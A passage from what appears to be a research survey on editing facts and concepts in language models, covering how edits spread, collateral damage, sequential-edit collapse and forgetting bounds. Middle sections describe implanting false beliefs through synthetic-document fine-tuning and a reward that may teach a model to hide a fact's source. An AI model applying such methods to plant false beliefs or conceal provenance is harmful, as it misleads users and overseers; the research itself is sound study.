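| Worked examples | 81.7% | 87.3% |

Weight edits do very badly here, and the results for Vicuna show that simply stating the fact is not reliable either. Worked examples of step-by-step thinking helped these models, but just telling them to think step by step did not. However, Zhao and colleagues took the examples from MQuAKE itself, so they were the same type of question as the test. They also asked each question in three wordings and counted it as correct if any one of the answers was right.

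A model can answer some of the questions correctly by repeating part of the edit. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) found that the object of an edit is also the final answer in 1,852 cases of a 3,000-case version of MQuAKE. For example, the prompt might say that Dawkins wrote *Misery* when the answer to the question is "Dawkins". The paper's proposed method, which has the model write out its reasoning, reportedly does not depend on this overlap. *Reason-KE++* raises the related worry that a model can reach the right answer through wrong steps, so it matters whether researchers check the steps as well as the answer.

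*EngramEdit* (2026) combines stored edits with written reasoning. It puts each new fact into a memory that becomes active when the fact comes up, and tests the result on edits from 3,000 MQuAKE cases. When the model reasons before answering, an intermediate step can activate the updated fact, which then guides later steps. The method still outperformed competing methods on four-hop questions.

When an edited model reasons in writing, a correct answer doesn't necessarily show that the edit spread to related facts in the network. If the model writes "Messi plays for Inter Miami" before naming his league, it only has to recall Inter Miami's league, which it could do before the edit. It may still answer "Ligue 1" when it has to answer without writing this first.

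### Editing the implied facts as well

Developers can also edit the implied facts directly instead of relying on an edit to spread to them. Huang and colleagues do this with Joint Neighbourhood Optimization (JNO), published in June 2026. For each edit, they use logical rules and a language model to list facts that should change with it, and they collect other facts that should stay the same. They then choose the new values for all the changing facts together before altering any weights.

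The facts have to be planned together because one matrix must produce all the new values. If the edited matrix $W'$ turns key $k_i$ into value $v_i$ and key $k_j$ into value $v_j$, then

$$W'(k_i - k_j) = v_i - v_j$$

If the two keys are 0.1 apart and the values are 5 apart, $W'$ must stretch the difference between the keys by a factor of 50, and such a strong response can disturb other inputs. If the keys are identical, the values must be identical too, and later layers have to tell the two questions apart. JNO therefore looks for the values that minimize

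$$\sum_i -\log P(o_i^* \mid v_i) \;+\; \alpha \sum_i (1 + d_i)\,\lVert v_i - Wk_i \rVert^2 \;+\; \beta \sum_{i<j} s_{ij}\,\lVert v_i - v_j \rVert^2$$

The first term pushes each value to produce its new answer $o_i^*$. The second keeps each value close to what the unedited matrix $W$ returns, with a weight $d_i$ that is larger when the value's key is close to the key of a fact to be preserved. The third pulls each pair of values together, with a weight $s_{ij}$ that is larger when their keys are close. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ scale the second and third terms. If the chosen values still fail to produce the right answers, JNO does not make the edit.

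Huang and colleagues made 839 edits to popular facts from RippleEdits in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They compared JNO with nine other methods, all of which also received the extra facts. JNO scored 72.1% on logical generalization and 72.4% on relation specificity, compared with 63.1% and 58.7% for the best of the other methods on each test. Its success rate on the edited facts was slightly lower than the best of the others, at 96.2% against 99.2%. Dropping the third term lowered logical generalization by about 11 points, while dropping the second lowered relation specificity by 16 points, so the two terms have largely separate effects.

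Refusing edits accounts for only part of the gain. JNO refused 3.7% of the edits, and without refusals it scored 66.4% on logical generalization, still higher than the other methods. Huang and colleagues also checked a sample of the facts that JNO had listed as implied by RippleEdits edits and found that 95.1% were implied.

These results are weak evidence of whether edits spread by themselves, because the developer supplies many of the consequences. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a finite list can't guarantee correct changes in facts outside it, and that testing on implied facts held back from the edit would give stronger evidence. Even with the extra facts, the edits failed more than a quarter of the logical generalization tests.

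### Fine-tuning on synthetic documents

Synthetic-document fine-tuning (SDF) gives the model far more text about the new fact. The developer first describes a world in which the fact is true, with background, supporting reasons and likely consequences. A language model then writes thousands of documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, and the developer fine-tunes the target model on them.

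In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply SDF implants a fact. They used 24 false claims, ranging from plausible news to an inverse cube law of gravity, and trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model on one claim at a time, with 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages for each. They compared SDF with the most effective of 20 persuasive prompts for each claim, and with AlphaEdit, which they applied as a series of one-sentence edits describing the false world.

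To see how far a claim spread, they gave the model tasks that depended on it without stating it. For the false claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, not 350°F, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. Both SDF and prompting led models to use the false claims in such tasks, except in practical tasks that depended on the most absurd claims. AlphaEdit mostly failed. Some claims taught with SDF affected distant topics. For example, a false law of gravity changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

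Slocum and colleagues challenged the claims by telling the model that its training had included something false, asking it to find errors in text that agreed with the claim, or having another model argue against it for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, whereas SDF models usually kept it unless it contradicted basic knowledge. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B with six false claims, up to 1,200 tokens of critical thinking had almost no effect on how often the model stood by them.

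The most absurd claims spread unevenly. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text stating it. Slocum and colleagues also trained classifiers to separate true from false statements by the model's activations. In the stricter version of this test, the classifiers detected most of the implanted falsehoods but missed all the claims about events after the model's training data ended, and three of five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues warn that a classifier may succeed by detecting quirks of the synthetic documents, so its success doesn't prove that the model treats a claim as false.

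SDF partly avoids the problem of undefined consequences, because the description of the false world specifies them. If gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, the description can include whether the Earth's year is still the same length. But this makes it harder to tell what the network inferred, since the training documents may have included some of the consequences. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents spread a claim better than paraphrases of the description, so the range of contexts matters as well as the number of repetitions.

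*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, November 2026) describes a method that avoids training a new model for every claim. Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on synthetic documents about many false facts, with each document's fact in a marked field before the text. After this training, a developer can write a new fact in the field, and the model should treat it as part of its existing knowledge. One test fact said that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. A model that treats this as true should give a high figure when asked for the elevation of Canada's capital.

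Their main measure is the share of answers that act on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions about facts the model had never seen in training, the share was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The original model's share was low partly because it nearly always cited the prompt when it acted on a fact, and the measure excludes those answers. These test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, but facts from two public datasets showed a similar trend with lower shares.

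For facts about events before the model's training data ended, the new method came close to ordinary SDF on questions about consequences and on rough estimates. It did worse on practical tasks and when users pushed back. Sutradhar and Roger then added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for using the fact without citing the prompt. The model then scored better when users pushed back, but the reward closely matched what those scores measured, so the model may simply have learned not to mention its source.

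### Whether the failures count against holism

These experiments can count only against the further assumption that a network keeps its answers consistent, because holism alone does not predict which answers an edit will change. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* gives three possible reasons for inconsistent answers: the editing method is poor, the model can't keep its answers consistent, or the model only reproduces its training text. The experiments partly distinguish between these reasons.

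Much of the failure is due to the editing methods. LLaMA did 29 points better on RippleEdits when the new fact was in the prompt than after a ROME edit, so it often had the necessary knowledge and could combine it with the new fact. Slocum and colleagues' tests show that changes to the weights can also affect distant conclusions, if the training documents are rich enough. The method also mattered in *KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models on hierarchies of facts, from broad ones such as what the DNA double helix is to details such as the year of its discovery. Edits with AlphaEdit tended to spread too far, especially from the broad facts, while removing knowledge with another method usually had too little effect beyond the target.

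The problem affects many editing methods. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports that nine leading methods failed completely on four datasets when the test questions contained a simple negation. They also did much worse when the model had to judge the new fact true or false instead of completing a sentence. Locate-then-edit methods and brief fine-tuning share the basic aim of making certain words likely after certain prompts. A model can meet that aim without treating the new fact as true anywhere else.

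The evidence therefore counts against the idea that a change to one fact spreads automatically to others through links stored in the network. When implied changes do follow, either the model has worked them out from the new fact while answering, or the developer has trained them in, directly or through documents that describe them. Localists predict the first case, but it also partly supports the holists, since the model does use its facts together when it reasons. A cleaner test would fine-tune a model on varied documents that mention the new fact but none of its consequences, then ask about those consequences without letting the model reason first.

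## Are facts that should stay the same damaged, and can the damage be predicted?

In a real language model, it is hard to tell whether a damaged fact was related to the edit, because nobody has a full list of what the model learned. Two groups of researchers avoided this problem by inventing a small world, training a model on it from scratch, and then editing the model.

### Edits in a world of three rings

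*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,048 made-up entities arranged in three rings. Every ring contains all the entities in a different random order, so knowing an entity's neighbours in one ring doesn't help predict its neighbours in the others. The only facts are which entity lies one, two, three or four places clockwise or anticlockwise from another, which gives eight relations per ring and 24 in total.

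They trained a two-layer transformer on random walks through these facts, leaving some facts out. For example, the training text might include that entity 7 follows entity 3, but never that entity 3 precedes entity 7. The model still got 94% to 99% of these withheld facts right, depending on the ring. Its activations for a given relation also formed a ring, with the entities in the correct order. The model had learned how its facts are related, so an edit to one could reasonably affect others in the same ring.

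Nishi and colleagues then used ROME, which rewrites a single weight matrix, to correct individual facts that the model had learned wrongly. On average, a correction lowered accuracy by 21.95 percentage points on the edited ring, by 22.64 points on a second ring, which supplied facts for the method to preserve, and by 21.83 points on the third, which played no part in the edit. The rings are independent, so correcting a fact about one should not change the model's answers about the other two. The damage varied widely between corrections, from almost none to a ruined model.

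To see what had happened inside the model, they measured the distance between the activation vectors of every pair of entities. If $D_\varnothing$ is the table of distances before the edit and $D_*$ the table after it, the distortion is

$$R(D_*) = \frac{\lVert D_* - D_\varnothing \rVert_F}{\lVert D_\varnothing \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Suppose three entities lie 3, 4 and 5 units apart, and an edit stretches the longest distance to 6. Each distance appears twice in the table, so the distortion is $\sqrt{2}/\sqrt{100}$, or about 0.14. Across the corrections, distortion accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy ($r^2 = 0.905$). Nishi and colleagues call this breakdown of the learned geometry representation shattering.

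They also wrote false facts into the model, moving the right answer one to four places along its ring:

| Places moved | Accuracy change, edited ring | Accuracy change, uninvolved ring | Distortion, compared with one place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 points | −1.8 points | 1 |
| 2 | −67.0 points | −67.0 points | 12.2 times |
| 3 | −77.1 points | −76.1 points | 14.6 times |
| 4 | −77.9 points | −77.9 points | 15.5 times |

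ROME's formula explains part of this pattern. The vector that an edit adds to other inputs is proportional to the difference between the new value and the old one, and neighbours on a ring probably have similar values. But on a smooth ring, moving an answer two places should change the value only about twice as much as moving it one place, so the twelvefold rise in distortion must have some further cause.

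Newer editing methods did less harm when they corrected errors. The uninvolved ring lost 6.5 points with MEMIT and 3.8 with AlphaEdit. But when the researchers moved an answer four places, that ring still lost 70 points with MEMIT and 66 with AlphaEdit.

A large weight change could cause both distortion and lost accuracy, so the close match between them does not prove that one causes the other. Nishi and colleagues treat varying the edit distance as an approximate intervention on the geometry, but say that it does not prove causation. A measure based on distances between vectors also misses any movement that all the vectors share.

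They looked for the same effect in Llama 3 8B, whose activations for the twelve months form a ring. With MEMIT, they made 36 edits to facts such as which month comes eight months after January, making each answer one, two or three months too early. The larger the error, the more the ring of months broke up and the worse the model did on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The decline was gradual, unlike the collapse in the small model.

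In tests on GPT-2 XL, the model was edited to place each of 25 European cities in another country. Moving a city to the country whose representation was farthest away caused on average 15% more distortion than moving it to the closest one. The effect therefore exists in models trained on ordinary text, but these tests suggest it is much milder there.

### Edits in random graphs

Takahashi and colleagues found much narrower damage in models trained on an artificial world of 200 entities and 50 relations. They made two versions of this world, one in which every possible link between entities was equally likely, and one in which a few entities had many links and most had few, as in real knowledge graphs. They trained GPT-2-style models with 6, 12 and 24 layers on each version.

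After a ROME edit, the models still gave the right answer for only 17% to 57% of the other facts about the same subject. For facts about other subjects with the same relation, the figure was at least 99% in all six models.

For most of the broken facts, the model did not switch to the new answer. In the 12-layer model trained on the uneven graph, the old answer was still the top answer for only 25% of same-subject facts. For another 57%, the old answer was still more likely than the newly written object, but a third answer was more likely than both. CounterFact only checks whether the old answer is more likely than the new one, so it would count these facts as undamaged too, for a total of 82%.

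The strength of the edit's push does not explain why the model lost far more same-subject facts than same-relation facts. In the 24-layer model trained on the uneven graph, the push was only 25% stronger on same-subject facts, yet the model lost 83% of them and 0.2% of the same-relation facts. Whether a push breaks a fact also depends on the push's direction and on how far the right answer was ahead of the other answers.

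In the uneven graph, edits to subjects with more links tended to do more damage. The rank correlation between a subject's number of links and the loss of accuracy was 0.82 to 0.94, compared with 0.26 to 0.33 in the even graph. This may be mostly because well-connected subjects have more facts to lose. If an edit breaks 60% of a subject's facts, a subject with 40 facts loses 24 and a subject with five loses three, even though each fact is equally likely to break. Subjects in the even graph have similar numbers of facts, which would make the correlation weaker.

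The two artificial worlds produced opposite results on how far damage spreads, probably in part because the models differ in size. Nishi and colleagues' model has only 24 dimensions for 2,048 entities, so two random directions in it typically overlap by $1/\sqrt{24}$, or about 0.2. Standard GPT-2 models have at least 768 dimensions, which gives an overlap of about 0.04, and Takahashi and colleagues' models stored only 200 entities. An edit in the 24-dimensional model will therefore disturb far more unrelated keys.

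The worlds also differ in structure. A model can answer every question about a ring from one shared geometry, so damage to that geometry affects every entity on the ring. A random graph has no such pattern, so a model has to memorize its facts more or less one by one. No experiment has separated the effect of structure from the effect of crowding. Testing a ring world in a model with several hundred dimensions would separate them, because damage due only to crowding should then shrink.

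### Damage in real language models

Researchers noticed early that standard tests missed side effects in real models. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023), Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues used the editing method ROME to make a GPT-2 model place the Louvre in Rome. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre before "Obama was born in", the edited model completed the sentence with "Rome". The researchers called such overly strong associations "loud facts".

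To detect them, they put the edited statement in front of CounterFact's questions about neighbouring subjects. After ROME edits to GPT-J, the share of questions on which the correct answer was more probable than the edit's new answer fell from 79% without the added statement to 33% with it. The unedited model's share also fell, from 83% to 63%, so the added statement alone accounts for a good part of the drop.

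These questions concern neighbours that the benchmark's designers chose in advance. FACTPROP, released in September 2026, lets researchers trace damage through many more facts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues built it from 432,562 facts about 100,015 entities for *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026). They used a language model to generate candidate facts and kept those that had one clear answer and could be verified in Wikidata.

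The researchers fine-tuned four models, with 2 to 31 billion parameters, on false facts such as Lyon being the capital of France. For each false fact, the training data contained 150 question-and-answer pairs about it and 500 about other things. At each distance from one to five hops, they sampled up to 30 facts that the model had answered correctly before fine-tuning. The flip rate is the share of these that the model got wrong after it.

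The flip rate across about 139,000 answers was 36%, ranging from 21% in Gemma 4 31B to 52% in Qwen3.5-9B. Damage on this scale would be serious in any practical update, and it occurred even though the training included pairs about other facts partly to prevent it.

#### Popular answers

Zhang and colleagues call a fact popular if many other facts have the same answer. "United States" is the most popular answer in the dataset. In all four models, popular facts flipped more often than facts with rare answers. This is surprising, because models usually find rare facts harder to learn. But the comparison covers only facts the models already knew, so it measures how well a fact survives rather than how well a model learns it.

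Popularity may partly reflect the type of relation. The most popular answers are likely to be countries and other broad categories, so popular facts may belong to a few relations that behave differently from the rest. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the two. Their measure of popularity is also only loosely related to fame, with a rank correlation of 0.31 with how often an entity's name appears in a sample of Wikipedia.

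They also conclude that updating a popular fact does more damage elsewhere, which is what the paper's title refers to, but their evidence is mixed. The pattern was clearest in Qwen3.5-9B, yet in a later experiment on the same model, updates to facts with rare answers flipped 85.1% of the tested facts, while updates to popular ones flipped 80.5%. Each group contained only ten updates, so the difference may be due to chance, but the result does not support the claim.

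Similar names explain little of the damage. When the updated and tested entities had nearly identical names, as with Apple Inc. and Apple Corps, 63.5% of answers flipped. But such pairs made up less than 1% of all pairs, and the overall correlation between name similarity and flipping was 0.05. Among facts at the same distance from the same update, the average correlation was practically zero. This rules out confusion over spelling as the main cause, but it doesn't test the interference view, because entities with different names can still have similar representations.

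#### Anchoring

Popularity also proved useful for limiting the damage. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty to the fine-tuning that discourages any change in the model's output on 100 selected questions, which they call anchors. They took the anchors from parts of the graph with no path to the facts under test. For Qwen3.5-9B, the flip rates were:

| Anchors | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | 5 hops |
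|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 79.6% | 79.2% | 76.3% | 74.6% |
| Random facts | 82.0% | 75.8% | 75.0% | 71.6% | 71.9% |
| Facts with rare answers | 92.5% | 72.1% | 67.8% | 66.4% | 65.2% |
| Popular facts | 81.1% | 66.1% | 69.5% | 63.4% | 63.9% |

Popular anchors worked best, but an average of 68.0% of the tested facts still flipped with them, compared with 79.8% without anchors. As few as five popular anchors helped. Their advantage over the other anchors was small, though, and rare facts made better anchors than random ones at every distance beyond one hop, which would be odd if popularity were what makes an anchor effective.

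### Whether the damage follows the links

Without anchors, the flip rate fell from 93.9% at the first hop to 79.6% at the second, but it was still 74.6% at the fifth. Zhang and colleagues interpret the flips at distant hops as errors that propagate through connected knowledge. If that were right, the damage should keep shrinking with distance. If each hop passed on a fixed share of the errors, about 85% based on the first two hops, the rate at the fifth hop should have been about 48%.

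The numbers fit better with general damage of about 75% to facts everywhere, plus extra damage near the edit of about 19 points at one hop and at most 5 points from the second hop onwards. Most of the flips in this experiment would therefore probably have happened even without a chain of links connecting the fact to the edit.

The anchor results also suggest that damage does not travel along links. Protecting the anchors lowered the flip rate of the tested facts by about 12 points on average, even though the anchors came from regions with no path to those facts. The protection must have preserved something that connected and unconnected facts have in common.

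In a further test, Zhang and colleagues trained models on batches of 100 false facts and tested them on facts that shared no entity with any of the updates:

| Model and source of updates | No anchors | Popular anchors | Random anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, CounterFact | 89.9% | 72.1% | 76.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B, CounterFact | 76.5% | 55.7% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, MQuAKE | 89.7% | 41.4% | 48.3% |
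| Gemma 4 31B, MQuAKE | 9.3% | 6.2% | 35.1% |

In three of the four cases, most of the supposedly unrelated facts flipped. These rates are not directly comparable with those for single updates, since 100 updates at once should do more harm, and two facts with no entity in common can still be two hops apart. Such heavy damage is avoidable, since the rate for Gemma was only 9.3%. Random anchors, which are meant to keep answers the same, raised that rate to 35.1%, so the results may vary a great deal between runs.

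Zhang and colleagues prepared 50 questions about things far from the update, none of which appeared in the training data. They explain that stable performance on these questions would show that the flips do not come from a general collapse, but they do not report the models' scores. If the models got nearly all 50 right, the damage would have to be confined to the region around the update, and the link explanation would look much stronger. That result seems unlikely, given flip rates of 75% five hops from the update.

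Some of the measured damage could also come from changes in how the model words its answers. Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted name, ignoring capitals and punctuation. A fine-tuned model that answers in a full sentence or adds a few words would fail this test even if it had not lost the fact.

### How unrelated facts can fail together

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, describe a mechanism that would produce general damage of this kind. They start from a simple memory in which the key for each fact is

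$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

All keys share the direction $\mu$, while $e_i$ is a random direction specific to one fact, and $\alpha$ sets how much the keys have in common. Random directions in a large space are almost at right angles, so the dot product of any two different keys is close to $\alpha$. A training step on a new fact moves the memory's output for an old fact in proportion to this dot product. With step size $\eta$, the average effect of many new facts on the output $z_a$ for old fact $a$ is therefore

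$$\Delta z_a \approx -\eta\,\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average gradient of the new facts' losses with respect to their outputs. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so they all move together, whether or not they have anything to do with the new facts.

How far the facts that should stay the same move depends on what the new answers have in common. If the new answers all come from one half of the vocabulary, each training step pushes the model towards that half, and it becomes less likely to give old answers from the other half. If they come from the whole vocabulary, the pushes mostly cancel.

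This model later recovered the old facts, even though training continued on only the new ones. Palit and colleagues trace the recovery to normalization, a step in transformers that rescales each vector to a standard length. When the vectors share a large shift, rescaling shrinks the part of each vector that distinguishes one fact from another. Telling the new facts apart eventually requires that part, so training reverses the shift. Meanwhile, a slower drift that differs for each fact keeps building up and does lasting damage.

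They found the same sequence in a small transformer trained on invented biographies. Subtracting the average change in the old facts' output scores removed the sudden collapse and left only the slow decline.

They then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, on new facts whose answers did not overlap with those of the old facts they tracked. The old facts became harder to recall. Recall later recovered when the new facts were about invented people with random employers and home towns, but never recovered when the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers. Palit and colleagues suggest that the kind of product helps predict the kind of manufacturer, so the shared shift remains useful and training does not undo it.

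In both cases, removing the strongest direction from the total change to each weight matrix brought back most of the old facts. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. This is good evidence that much of the damage was a shared shift, though it comes from one small model, and the two sets of new facts differed in other ways.

A shared shift of this kind leaves the distances between representations the same, at least before normalization, so $R(D_*)$ would barely change. Shattered geometry is therefore only one way an edit can make a model fail on unrelated questions.

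The mechanism may also explain the FACTPROP results. Repeating one false answer in 150 phrasings is an extreme case of new answers with something in common, even when mixed with 500 other questions. A shared shift would affect facts at every distance, and a few anchors anywhere in the graph could counteract it. Removing the strongest direction from FACTPROP's updates and measuring the flip rates again would test this explanation. If the rates fell sharply at distant hops but stayed high at one hop, little of the distant damage would be due to links.

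Other work suggests that a model can retain a fact even when it answers incorrectly. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models learned new facts in twenty successive rounds. Even when a model got an early fact wrong after the last round, the fact was still detectable in the probabilities the model gave to possible answers.

### Damage from repeated edits

Keeping a model up to date takes many edits, and their small side effects can add up. How quickly they add up depends on the editing method. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) reports that ROME's scores for keeping earlier edits and for leaving other facts alone both fell to zero by the 25th edit to GPT-2 XL, and the same happened in GPT-J. MEMIT kept perfect scores in the same test on GPT-J.

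Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, looked for the cause of the collapse in the structure of the weights. Any weight matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, each with its own direction and strength. A model's general abilities depend heavily on the strongest pieces, and repeated edits gradually disrupted these as performance collapsed. Protecting those pieces' directions from edits preserved much more of the models' general ability in tests with up to 20,000 edits.

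Collapse is easy to miss with the usual tests. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 successive edits with each of five combinations of model and method. In three of them, the model then scored no better than random guessing on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The edits still had a perfect success rate, and the standard check on unrelated facts showed no sign of damage.

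Anand also found damage that does not show up in MMLU scores. He gave models a passage that contradicted something they had learned and measured how strongly they preferred their own answer to the passage's. This preference should vary, because a good model trusts some passages more than others. After 1,000 carefully tuned edits to Qwen2.5-7B, its MMLU score was unchanged, but its preferences varied 36% less across facts that nobody had edited, so it had become less discriminating about when to believe a document. General damage to the weights does not seem to be the reason, because adding random noise to them harmed this ability less than MEMIT did, even when the noise cut the MMLU score from 63% to 37%.

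Heavy damage can be avoided, however. *EngramEdit*, which stores new facts in a separate memory, kept over 96% of a model's average score on six general tasks after 5,000 successive edits. It changes only the memory entries for selected word sequences and penalizes large changes to entries that the model uses often. An edit still interferes with other inputs that use the same entries, but far fewer inputs share an entry than share an ordinary weight matrix.

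### Predicting which facts will break

Several properties of a fact or an edit are associated with damage. The studies measured damage differently, so the strengths below are only roughly comparable:

| Predictor | Where researchers tested it | Link with damage | Available before the edit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion of representations | Three-ring world | $r^2 = 0.905$ | No |
| Distance between old and new answer | Three-ring world | Loss of under 2 points at one place, 67 or more beyond | Yes, if the geometry is known |
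| Same subject as the edit | Random graphs | 17–57% of facts survive, compared with at least 99% for the same relation | Yes |
| Number of links of the edited subject | Random graphs | Rank correlation 0.82–0.94 or 0.26–0.33, depending on the graph | Yes |
| Similarity of activations | Three language models | Rank correlation 0.70–0.92 | Yes |
| Similarity of gradients | Three language models | Rank correlation 0.31–0.69 | Yes |
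| Popularity of the answer | FACTPROP | Higher flip rate in all four models | Yes |
| Similarity of names | FACTPROP | Correlation 0.05 | Yes |

Distortion is the measure most closely linked with damage, but a developer can measure it only after making the edit, when testing the model's answers is just as easy. Among the predictors available beforehand, similarity of activations looks the most useful for real models. Baser and colleagues found this for edits to single facts, and it may not hold for fine-tuning that shifts all old facts together. If every fact moves by the same amount, similarity to the target can't distinguish which facts will fail. Damage then depends on how far ahead the right answer was before the shift and whether the shift favours one of its rivals.

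All of these predictors rank facts by risk at best. A developer with a list of facts the model must retain, such as drug doses, would want to know how likely the model is to lose each one. Su and Zhang (2026) tried to calculate this before a fine-tuning run in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* For each protected fact, they tracked the margin, which is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong answer. The model forgets the fact when the margin falls below zero.

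Su and Zhang carried out one trial run, repeated it with small nudges to the weights, and recorded how each margin responded. A linear model built from these responses predicted the effects of new nudges with correlations from 0.974 to 0.998. But it failed to predict forgetting, and all five predictions they had registered in advance were wrong on new data. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any they had tested the linear model on. The approximation behind gradient similarity has the same weakness with large weight changes.

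Su and Zhang had more success with a cautious upper limit on the risk. Let $a$ be the smallest gap between the fact's margin and a boundary just above zero during the trial run, and let $u$ measure how much the fact's response to nudges changes over that run. If $a$ is larger than $u$, the limit is

$$P(\text{forgotten}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{(a-u)^2}{2\,\big(V + c\,(a-u)/3\big)}\right)$$

where $V$ is an estimate of the total random variation in the margin, doubled for caution, and $c$ is the most that one training step can move it. With $a = 1$, $u = 0.4$, $V = 0.03$ and $c = 0.05$, the limit is about 1%. If $u$ is 0.8 instead, it rises to about 55%, which is useless as a guarantee. Strictly, the formula applies to the linear model, and the estimate of the variation was too low for most facts, so Su and Zhang had to test whether the limit also holds for real training runs.

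They did so under 112 conditions, with models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The rule certified a fact as safe if its limit was below 5%. It certified about 24% of the facts that had survived the trial run, and the models forgot none of these in 34,256 checks. A simpler version that ignores $u$ certified 81% of the facts but failed in 14 conditions, each time on facts for which $u$ was at least as large as $a$. Most facts with such a large $u$ also survived, so the stricter rule leaves many safe facts uncertified.

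The guarantee covers an even smaller share of real-world facts. On true facts from CounterFact, the strict rule certified 3% in one model and 10% in another. The measurements for a 40-step run took about as much compute as 38 more runs, while 59 test runs without a failure would support the same 5% limit directly. The method also requires plain gradient descent, because under Adam, the optimizer most developers use, the responses stopped being proportional to the nudges after about ten steps.

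## What happens when a whole concept or trait is changed

Some changes to concepts and traits spread much further than changes to facts, but others hardly spread at all. One might expect them all to spread further because they apply more broadly. A concept such as "publisher" covers thousands of companies, and a trait such as honesty can affect the answer to almost any question, whereas an edit to a fact such as Messi's team concerns one person.

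### Rewriting a definition

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, edited the definitions of 452 concepts. Their benchmark, ConceptEdit, replaces each concept's definition with that of another concept. For example, an edit might give "publisher" the definition of "skyscraper", a very tall building. If the model uses the new definition to decide what counts as a publisher, it should then deny that Victoria University Press is one.

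The Instance Change score is the share of a concept's known instances that the model no longer places in the concept after the edit. Concept Consistency uses GPT-4 to judge whether the definition the edited model writes is closer to the new one or the old one. This check is useful because the standard success score only tests whether the model predicts each next word of the new definition. A model can score 100% and still drift from that definition when it writes one by itself.

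These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 chat model, with edits that swapped definitions within one broad class:

| Method | Predicts the new definition | Same, when rephrased | Instances that left the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 89.6% | 0.7% |
| ROME | 92.5% | 70.9% | 32.7% |
| MEMIT | 91.2% | 78.5% | 30.8% |
| New definition in the prompt | 89.2% | 87.4% | 3.8% |

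Fine-tuning shows the largest gap between changing a concept's definition and changing which things belong to it. The fine-tuned model wrote definitions closer to the new one for 366 concepts and closer to the old one for 71, but it still placed almost all instances in their original concepts. The model seems to store what a publisher is separately from which things are publishers, as localists would expect. Wang and colleagues also ran causal tracing on the concept "publisher" and found that attention in the first ten layers had a large effect on the model's answers about whether something is a publisher. ROME and MEMIT change only MLP layers, which may be why they often get these answers wrong.

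It might also be reasonable for a model to keep its old answers, though the benchmark counts this as a failure. Someone who reads that "publisher" means a very tall building could treat this as an odd dictionary entry and go on using the word as everyone else does.

Another weakness of Instance Change is that a model can score 100% by answering "no" to every membership question. *RelEdit* (Niu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) added tests that expose this. One of them, Portability, checks whether the model now counts instances that fit the new definition as members of the concept. After the publisher edit, for example, the model should count the Empire State Building as a publisher.

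After ROME edits to concept definitions in LLaMA 2, the model scored 99.7% on predicting the new definitions. However, it still classified 59.3% of the old instances as belonging to their concepts, and it classified only 19.5% of the instances that fitted the new definitions as belonging. Its answers about instances therefore followed the old definitions more closely than the new ones.

High Portability scores can also be misleading. GPT-2 XL, a small model, apparently scored high just because it tended to answer "yes". With the new definition in the prompt, it accepted 95% of the instances that fitted the definition but also 95% of the old ones, and it kept only 48% of its previous answers about unrelated concepts and instances.

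Niu and colleagues also tested whether the edited model places the concept in the broad class of its new definition. When the old and new definitions come from the same class, an unedited model would pass this test, so only swaps between classes show whether the edit spread. On those swaps, ROME scored 49.3% and MEMIT 51.8%, compared with 79.4% for stating the new definition in the prompt. Adding three or five related edits about instances improved MEMIT's membership scores. Similarly, in Huang and colleagues' joint edits to facts, more of the consequences appeared after the developer supplied some of them.

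The two benchmarks give different results for fine-tuning. Niu and colleagues report that it scored only 47.0% at predicting the new definition and moved 15.9% of instances, while Wang and colleagues report 100% and 0.7% on a similar model. The results must depend heavily on how long and how hard one trains, so neither pair of figures describes fine-tuning in general.

### Removing a concept from an image generator

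Developers remove concepts from image generators to stop them from producing nudity, copyrighted styles or pictures of real people. Most of the research uses Stable Diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a text prompt. At each step a network predicts the noise $\epsilon$ to remove. A common way to erase a concept $c_e$ is to fine-tune the network until it treats that concept like a substitute $c_s$, often an empty prompt. If $\theta$ stands for the old weights and $\theta'$ for the new ones, the training minimizes

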